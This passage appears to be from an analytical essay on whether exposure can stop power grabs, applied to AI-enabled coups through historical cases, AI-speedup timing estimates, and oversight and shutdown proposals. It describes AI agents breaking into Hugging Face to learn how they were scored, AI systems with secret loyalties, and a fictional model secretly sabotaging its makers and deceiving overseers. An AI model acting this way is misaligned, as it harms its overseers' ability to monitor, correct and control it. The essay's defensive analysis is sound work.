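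Progress in the talks has been slow. Silva Santos's *Venezuela Talks Hit 100 Days, No Vote Date* (2026) reported that when the talks passed 100 days on 14 November, the government had freed some prisoners and begun an overhaul of the courts. The fourth round ended on 23 November with hardly anything new. Teletica's *Venezuela* (2026) says people had expected that round to bring changes at the electoral council or the release of more political prisoners. Jorge Rodríguez, the government's chief negotiator, is the acting president's brother and ran Maduro's 2024 campaign.

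The next round of talks begins on 10 December (Silva, 2026, *Venezuela Talks Still Lack an Election Date*). Some people close to the process doubt that the talks will soon produce an election timetable (Moleiro, 2026, *Las jornadas de diálogo*). Maduro has lost power, but the officials who governed with him have not, and no one has yet taken office on the basis of the votes that the opposition documented in 2024.

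### The eight political cases compared

| Case | What came out | Essential supporters | Who controlled force | Response time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, 2000 | A video of the intelligence chief bribing a congressman | Members of Congress, television owners, army commanders | The president and intelligence chief, through friendly commanders | 66 days | Halt; prison later |
| Watergate, 1972–74 | Recordings of the president obstructing an investigation | Republican senators | The president, though the army would have accepted his removal | Nearly 26 months from the burglary, four days from the last transcript | Resignation; a pardon for Nixon, convictions for associates |
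| South Korea, 2024 | The president's own announcement of martial law | Soldiers and police sent to the parliament | The president, but his troops hesitated | About two and a half hours to the vote, six to the end of martial law | Halt; prison later |
| Turkey, 2016 | A private tip-off about a coup | Pilots, unit commanders, undecided officers | Both sides, with most of the army outside the plot | About four hours to the flight ban, under a day to the coup's collapse | Halt; then a vast purge |
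| Italy, 1924–25 | Links between a murder and the prime minister's circle | The king, allied politicians | The king had the army, Mussolini the Blackshirts | No effective response | Open dictatorship after nearly seven months |
| Germany, 1931 | Draft decrees for Nazi emergency rule | Officials and politicians who tolerated the party | The government | No effective response | Hitler became chancellor after 14 months |
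| Turkey, 2013 | Alleged bribery around the government | Police, prosecutors, the ruling party's deputies | The government | No effective response | The government removed the investigators and stayed in office |
| Venezuela, 2024 | Tally sheets showing that the president had lost | Generals, electoral council, highest court | The president | None at home; foreign troops came after more than 17 months | Maduro removed, his colleagues still in office |

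The quality of the evidence does not explain why disclosure worked in some cases and failed in others. The Venezuelan sheets were stronger proof than the Turkish major's tip-off in 2016, which rested only on what he knew of his own part in the plan, yet disclosure failed in Venezuela and worked in Turkey. Control of the army or police does not reliably predict the outcome either. The presidents of Peru, the United States and South Korea all commanded their armies and lost, while the German government had the army and police on its side and let the plotters go.

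A better explanation is that in the four successes, people who could block the wrongdoers had reason to think they would suffer personally if they did not. The Turkish intelligence chief learned that officers were coming to seize him. South Korean legislators knew soldiers were heading for the chamber. Republican senators found out three months before an election that Nixon had deceived them. In Peru, the politicians on Montesinos's payroll saw he could no longer protect them.

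Where disclosure failed, the people who could have stopped the wrongdoers were not the obvious victims. Matteotti was a socialist, unlike the king. Best's decrees threatened communists and Jews, while Brüning needed the Nazis' help. Erdoğan's deputies belonged to a party that was still winning elections. Venezuela's generals would probably have lost more from a change of government than from a stolen election. Similarly, customers left companies that had cheated them more readily than companies that had poisoned somebody else's river.

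#### Where the explanation strains

The people who held back were sometimes in more danger than they realised. In 1934 an SS squad killed Kurt von Schleicher, the general who had helped devise the policy of taming the Nazis, and Brüning fled Germany. Italian voters abolished the monarchy in 1946 over its association with Fascism. Even when a disclosure reveals a plan that would harm the people able to stop it, they have to recognise the danger while they still have the power to act.

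Some people also acted on principle. The major who reported the Turkish coup took a risk that he could have avoided by flying as ordered. In Washington, two officials gave up their posts rather than dismiss the Watergate prosecutor. Principled people like these often start the effort to stop wrongdoers, but in these cases someone with more power and a more selfish reason had to finish it.

Venezuela is a difficult case for a different reason, because Maduro did eventually lose power. It seems more accurate to treat this as a removal by force in which disclosure played a small part than as a success for exposure, which would break the pattern. An American government with different priorities could have left him in place, as the United States had for the previous year and a half.

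### Why eight cases cannot settle it

If a feature appears by luck in four of the eight cases, the chance that those four are exactly the successes is one in 70. A person who tried 50 unrelated features like this would have about an even chance of finding at least one that fitted perfectly. Anyone who reads eight histories closely will notice dozens of things about them, so a perfect fit is weak evidence until the feature has also predicted the outcome of a case that nobody used to find it.

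The cases are not all independent. Two come from Turkey and involve the same leader and the same suspected movement, and the conflict over the 2013 investigation helps explain why officers under suspicion expected a purge in 2016. The wrongdoing also varies, since Nixon and Erdoğan were protecting themselves in offices they had won, while the Turkish officers of 2016 wanted to overthrow a government. Counting only attempts to seize power would leave even fewer cases in the table.

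These cases are also famous, and dramatic cases are more likely to become famous. Plotters who gave up after a colleague found out may have left no record. Suppose other people discover 100 plots early. In 70 of them, the plotters quietly stop and nobody writes about it. The other 30 go ahead, and exposure stops 15 of them. A historian would find only those 30 cases and conclude that exposure works half the time, when it worked in 85 of the 100.

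The error can also go in the opposite direction because, as with the companies, failed warnings often go unrecorded. Historians know about Samet Kuşçu, a Turkish major who was imprisoned after reporting a conspiracy, largely because the men he accused later took part in a successful coup. If they had backed out, he might be remembered as a liar. We don't know which kind of missing case is more common, so the even split in the table doesn't tell us how often exposure works.

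### Where an AI-backed case would fall

A company head caught while the state is still stronger would be in a position most like that of the Nazis in 1931. The police could search the company's offices that day. But the government might not want them to if it needed the company's AI to keep up with a foreign rival, much as Brüning needed Nazi cooperation to extend Hindenburg's term as president. Officials might accept an assurance that the plan was one employee's foolish draft, and hope that closer partnership would make the company more responsible.

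Evidence that an AI had a secret loyalty would make exposure more likely to stop a power grab, because generals would learn from it that they were targets, as Turkey's intelligence chief, Hakan Fidan, was in the 2016 coup attempt. A whistleblower would therefore do better to tell the people the plot would remove than to rely on those it might benefit.

If a company and a head of state attempted a power grab together, the closest precedent would be Turkey in 2013. The investigators would report to people they were investigating, who could reassign them and call the inquiry a foreign plot. AI could make it easier to obstruct the inquiry. Erdoğan had to find new officers who would refuse the prosecutor's orders, but a government that used AI to conduct investigations might only have to change the system's instructions.

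A head of state with a loyal automated army would be in a position similar to Maduro's, but stronger. Maduro had to keep his generals content and watch them for disloyalty, and a leader with such an army would have to do much less of that.

Anyone who securely held decisive AI capability would need a separate row at the bottom of the table. They would have no essential supporters, and even a foreign intervention like the one that removed Maduro would fail against them. An investigator should check how many cells a new case already shares with that row.

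## Judging whether the response would come in time

A disclosure can halt a power grab only if the response takes effect before the plotters stop needing anyone outside the plot. If officials would need four months to secure a company's computers and the plotters will reach that point in three, the disclosure will fail even if everybody believes it and wants to act.

Past cases give some idea of how long people take to respond. The time left is harder to estimate, because it depends on how fast the plotters' AI is improving and on what else they still have to build.

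### How long people have taken

| Case | What took away the wrongdoers' means | Time after the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2024 | Parliament's vote, then the end of martial law | Two and a half to six hours |
| Turkey, 2016 | A flight ban, crowds and loyal troops | Under a day |
| Peru, 2000 | Congress and the president's own allies | 66 days |
| Boeing, 2018–19 | Regulators grounded the aircraft | About four months |
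| Theranos, 2015–16 | A regulator revoked the laboratory's certificate | About nine months |
| Volkswagen, 2014–15 | Regulators refused to approve new models | More than a year |
| Venezuela, 2024–26 | American forces captured the president | More than 17 months |
| Watergate, 1972–74 | Republican senators deserted the president | Nearly 26 months |
| Facebook 2021, Italy 1924, Germany 1931, Turkey 2013 | Nothing | No effective response |

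These times depend heavily on which event we count from. Nixon resigned only four days after the last transcript came out, and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash. In the slow cases, most of the time was spent establishing facts that nobody could explain away, and the final step was quick.

The response time therefore includes time to check the evidence, agree on what to do, and do it. South Korea's legislators could skip most of the checking and agreeing because the violation was public and the remedy was already in the constitution.

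### How fast AI is improving

The best public evidence on the pace of AI progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

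The main measure is an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research.

METR had several reservations. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. The lower estimate might mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Outsiders therefore can't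 check much of the reasoning.

Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to more complex work. That caveat applies strongly to planning a coup. But plotters who want a better AI workforce would first use AI for programming and research, where the evidence is stronger.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures by April, although Epoch attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

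#### Why the pace could keep rising

Doubling overall progress implies a much larger increase in research effort. Cotra (2026) works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

AI improves because developers use more computing power and find better algorithms. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, it has to be roughly two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power stays on its old trend, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of the research work. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much work.

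Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies the researchers' work by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve. If better AI keeps increasing this number, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls it naive, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

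### A worked example

The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose plotters need AI so far ahead of what they have now that developing it would take 12 months at the 2024–25 pace. To find how long it takes at a faster pace, divide 12 by the multiple:

| Pace, compared with 2024–25 | Source of the figure | Months needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The old pace | 12 |
| 1.1 | METR's lowest alternative analysis | 10.9 |
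| 1.4 | METR's figure with other developers included | 8.6 |
| 2 | METR's overall judgement | 6 |
| 2.9 | METR's highest alternative analysis | 4.1 |
| 4 | Hypothetical further acceleration | 3 |

If a disclosure came at the start of this period and the plotters lacked only better AI, the responses to the South Korea, Turkey (2016), Peru, Boeing and Theranos cases would have fitted within the 12 months. The Theranos response would miss a six-month deadline, and the Boeing response would miss a three-month one. Only the responses in South Korea, Turkey and Peru would be fast enough for every row of the table. The Watergate and Volkswagen responses would be too slow even at the old pace.

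The uncertainty in METR's estimate is large enough to change whether a response would count as timely. Theranos lost its certificate after about nine months, which would have been soon enough at 1.1 times the old pace but slightly too late at 1.4 times.

Assuming a constant speedup may also overestimate the time available to respond. If the plotters start at twice the old pace and double their speed after three months, they make six months' worth of progress in the first three months and the remaining six months' worth in another month and a half. They finish in four and a half months, and Boeing's regulators would have had about two weeks to spare.

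Physical work would slow the plotters down. Suppose they also need six months to build robots, can't start until the better AI is ready, and can't speed up the building. At twice the old pace, developing the AI takes six months, so they need 12 months in total. At four times the old pace, it takes three, so they need nine. A plot that lacks only a better model could therefore reach the point of independence much sooner than one that lacks factories, though AI may speed up construction too.

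Outsiders may not have the whole period to respond. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay on secret AI projects, guesses that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after they have it. It also predicts that leaders will keep the most important advances secret for longer. If insiders stayed silent for three of the six months in the example, outsiders would have three months left, and Boeing's regulators would again have been too late.

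### When to disclose

Somebody who discovers a plot early has little evidence, perhaps a few orders that could have an innocent explanation. Months later they might have a finished model with a secret loyalty that auditors can find, but by then the army might already be using that model to control its drones.

The next set of invented numbers shows how these two changes combine:

| Months before independence | Chance that people believe the disclosure | Chance that they could then stop the plot | Chance of a halt |
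|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| 9 | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| 6 | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| 3 | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| 0 | 95% | 0% | 0% |

The best time to disclose in the table is six months before independence, but a real whistleblower would not know how many months remained. Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *The Closing Window* that people understand AI development too poorly to recognise a point of no return when they reach it. Barnett is writing about governments' ability to restrain AI in general, but the point of no return for a plot inside one company would be at least as hard to identify. In the table, disclosing six months too early halves the chance of a halt, while disclosing six months too late removes it, so a whistleblower who is unsure of the timing should lean towards going early.

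If a whistleblower goes public early and the warning seems to come to nothing, people may ignore the next one, a risk the table leaves out. The whistleblower could reduce this risk by first giving dated copies of the evidence to an independent body that can keep them safe and ask for more evidence, then going public when something confirms the suspicion. This would not work if the body reported to the plotters.

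#### Exposure can make the plotters hurry

The tip-off in Turkey in 2016 made the plotters start six hours early. If exposed, an AI company's leaders who had planned to wait another six months might likewise strike within days, using whatever they had. The response would then have to come before the earliest date they could act, which might be much sooner than the date they had chosen.

A rushed attempt is also more likely to fail. If the plotters would have a 90 per cent chance of success in six months but have only a 30 per cent chance today, a disclosure that provokes them into acting now improves the country's prospects, even though it brings the violence forward. If their chances today are already almost as good, the disclosure helps little.

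If a company head is behind the plot, officials should try to secure the data centres before the news breaks, or in the same hour. A private warning to officials might only reach the plotter when the plotter is the head of state, so the evidence would have to go to the public and to several institutions simultaneously. It would also have to be released all at once, because instalments would give the plotters weeks to prepare.

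### A real test: the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The main purpose of the attack was apparently to find out how OpenAI was scoring the agents.

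Nobody was trying to seize power, and OpenAI let outside investigators in. But the case shows how quickly people act when evidence of dangerous AI behaviour becomes public:

- On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful results, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026).
- METR published its findings on 26 August. Two of its staff and a contractor had spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).
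- From 20 September to 1 October OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. A different problem prompted this pause: a research model had gained limited access to the internet, as OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).
- On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that weak safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

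OpenAI released a new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, around the time of the lawsuit. The exposure led to investigation, delay and new safeguards, but the company kept building more capable AI. Few of the people involved had asked it to stop, so this doesn't count as a failed attempt to stop it.

The company under scrutiny acted within seven weeks, but a plotter in charge of OpenAI would have had no reason to pause. California took roughly four months just to file a lawsuit, which is longer than the shortest period in the worked example. It might have moved faster against an attempted coup, but it would still have needed a way to stop the computers.

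### A fictional test: the leaked memo in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in 2025, describes two different endings that follow the same disclosure. The danger there comes from an AI system with its own goals, whereas a person would lead a power grab. The timing problem is the same, because people have to act while the system still depends on them.

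In September 2027 the fictional company OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 doing its research, and they make a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week. The safety team writes a memo about signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against the company. The leadership hesitates to stop because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

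A whistleblower gives the memo to *The New York Times* in October. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause. The White House, which also fears that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, sets up an oversight committee of company leaders and government officials. It considers replacing the chief executive but backs off after employees protest.

In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The company makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. In November it starts using Agent-5, which Agent-4 has secretly designed to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 then wins officials' trust and makes sure they never see evidence that would make them stop it. December is probably the last month in which people could have regained control, so they had at most three months to act after the leak.

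In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. It leaves Agent-4 running at first but locks the shared memory that its copies use to coordinate. This limited step gives the company time to bring in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies. The copies contradict one another, and the company shuts the model down once the researchers have found enough evidence.

In the story, the same leak succeeds or fails depending on how two committee members vote. Because those votes are fictional, the story isn't evidence of the odds. It does illustrate how a disclosure can come in time and still leave the decision to people with a stake in carrying on. The government has to create the committee during the crisis, and it gives seats to the company under suspicion.

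In the slowdown ending, exposure deals with a disloyal AI, but it does so by helping to concentrate power in human hands, which creates a new danger. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the president uses emergency powers to shut down the projects of its five leading American competitors and transfer most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent, and a small group of executives and officials controls it.

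Real progress has been roughly as fast as in the scenario. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the scenario's forecasters estimated that events were moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as they had predicted. After METR's assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put AI's contribution to research several months ahead of the scenario (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). Neither comparison makes the rest of the scenario more likely, but both make a response time of a year look risky.

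### What has to be ready beforehand

A disclosure works faster if people have already decided who will check it and what will follow. Four arrangements would help.

#### An authority independent of the accused

Somebody has to be able to examine the evidence and give a binding order without the accused's permission. If the accused heads a company, that could be a government office with technical staff and a legal right to enter data centres. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic, but the company agreed to it and decided which details METR could publish. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions, so readers at least know that something was removed. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the full evidence.

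A government office would not help if the head of state were involved. *Training AGI in Secret* argues that leaders of a secret AI project would have good reason to involve the president early, so that he would see a later whistleblower as a traitor. It adds that probably no other part of the American government could shut the project down without his approval. In that case, a court or legislature would need to hold the authority, with its own experts and a legal power that did not depend on the president's consent. Soldiers and data-centre operators would also need to know in advance whose orders were lawful.

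#### A way to cut off computing power

In *AI 2027*, the government and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres before the crisis. OpenAI has since built a similar central system for itself, which it reports can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In a power grab, however, the company's leaders might refuse to give that order. An independent authority would need its own means of stopping the machines, such as control over the power supply, and regular drills to show that it worked.

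Barnett notes that a relatively small number of large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, which makes this easier. He describes a system in which governments move all large groups of AI chips into monitored sites and track new chips from the factory. If the monitoring became unreliable, governments could disconnect the chips and let foreign inspectors confirm that they had done so.

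A cut-off becomes less effective once the plotters have a finished model. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but that a small group of chips can run it. A hidden copy could therefore still help the plotters with advice or hacking. But they would need many chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies as a workforce, so losing the large data centres would hurt them.

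Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed for training. Published estimates of the annual reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold. A model that takes 30,000 chips to train today might take 10,000 in a year, or only 500. An authority that could watch every large data centre might find a project using 10,000 chips but miss one using 500.

#### Comparable AI in other hands

Opponents with a system about as good as the plotters' could search a stored model for a secret loyalty, defend government networks and keep services running during a shutdown. A rival's lag matters more as progress speeds up. Shortly before Agent-4 appears, OpenBrain's researchers are working at 25 times the ordinary pace, so a rival two months behind is behind by about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

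*AI 2027* places OpenBrain's American rivals three to nine months behind it. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a variant in which two strong competitors are only one month behind, because by early 2026 several real companies seemed to be competing for the lead. A smaller lead is better for opponents of a coup if they have arranged access to the rivals' best internal models in advance.

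A slower pace would also help. Some of the same forecasters have proposed an international deal under which several companies in different countries would advance together. One of them, Thomas Larsen, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that this could spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one.

#### Agreed triggers

People lose time arguing about whether the evidence is serious enough. They could settle some of this beforehand, for example by agreeing that the army will suspend every copy of a military model within a day if two independent laboratories find a secret loyalty in it. Each unit would then know what the others were supposed to do.

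Companies can also set triggers for ending secrecy. *Training AGI in Secret* suggests that they promise to publish their internal systems' best results once those systems reach a certain score, and to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models. Employees would be free to criticise the company's safety arguments in public.

A trigger is weak if the company itself decides when it has gone off. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. In its public report in August 2026, the company put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company admitted in the private version that it might already have passed that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July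 models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Here the two disagreed over a close estimate, and plotters would have a much stronger motive to interpret the numbers in their own favor.

### Objections to preparing a shutdown

Acting on a false alarm could interrupt hospitals, banks and other services that depend on the same data centres. That risk is a good reason to start with a short pause in internal research and leave customers' services running, as long as officials can be sure that the plotters are not using those services as cover. It is a weaker reason to deny officials the power altogether, because without a limited measure they would have to choose between doing nothing and using force.

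Stopping one country's leading company might also hand the lead to a foreign rival. The committee accepts this argument in one ending of *AI 2027*, and a plotter could use it in any country. An international agreement would weaken it only if each side could check that the others had stopped. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, draws the same lesson from a mathematical model of racing companies, in which stopping and racing to disaster are both stable outcomes when trust is moderate. A government that expects a rival to keep going will hesitate to use the switch, even if it works well.

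The most serious objection is that somebody could seize the power to shut down AI systems. A president could use it to turn off the systems of courts, newspapers and political opponents while keeping the army's running. The export-control order of June 2026 showed how quickly officials can take a model away from its users. Building a better shutdown mechanism might therefore help the kind of plotter who is hardest to stop.

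Dividing the power reduces this risk but can slow the response. Suppose that three separate bodies each have an 80 per cent chance of acting in time against a real plot, and a 5 per cent chance of agreeing to a wrongful shutdown. If they decide independently, the results are:

| Who must agree | Chance of stopping a real plot | Chance of a wrongful shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 99% | 14% |
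| Any two of the three | 90% | 0.7% |
| All three | 51% | About 0.01% |

Requiring two of the three bodies to agree keeps most of the protection and removes most of the danger. But this calculation doesn't hold if one person appoints all three or if they all rely on the same AI for advice.

The law could also let the authority pause computers but never seize or transfer them, and make each order lapse after a week unless the legislature renewed it. These limits would have kept the president in *AI 2027* from giving OpenBrain its rivals' computers. But they would not restrain a president whose automated army already obeyed him, because he could ignore them and keep the power to pause computers.
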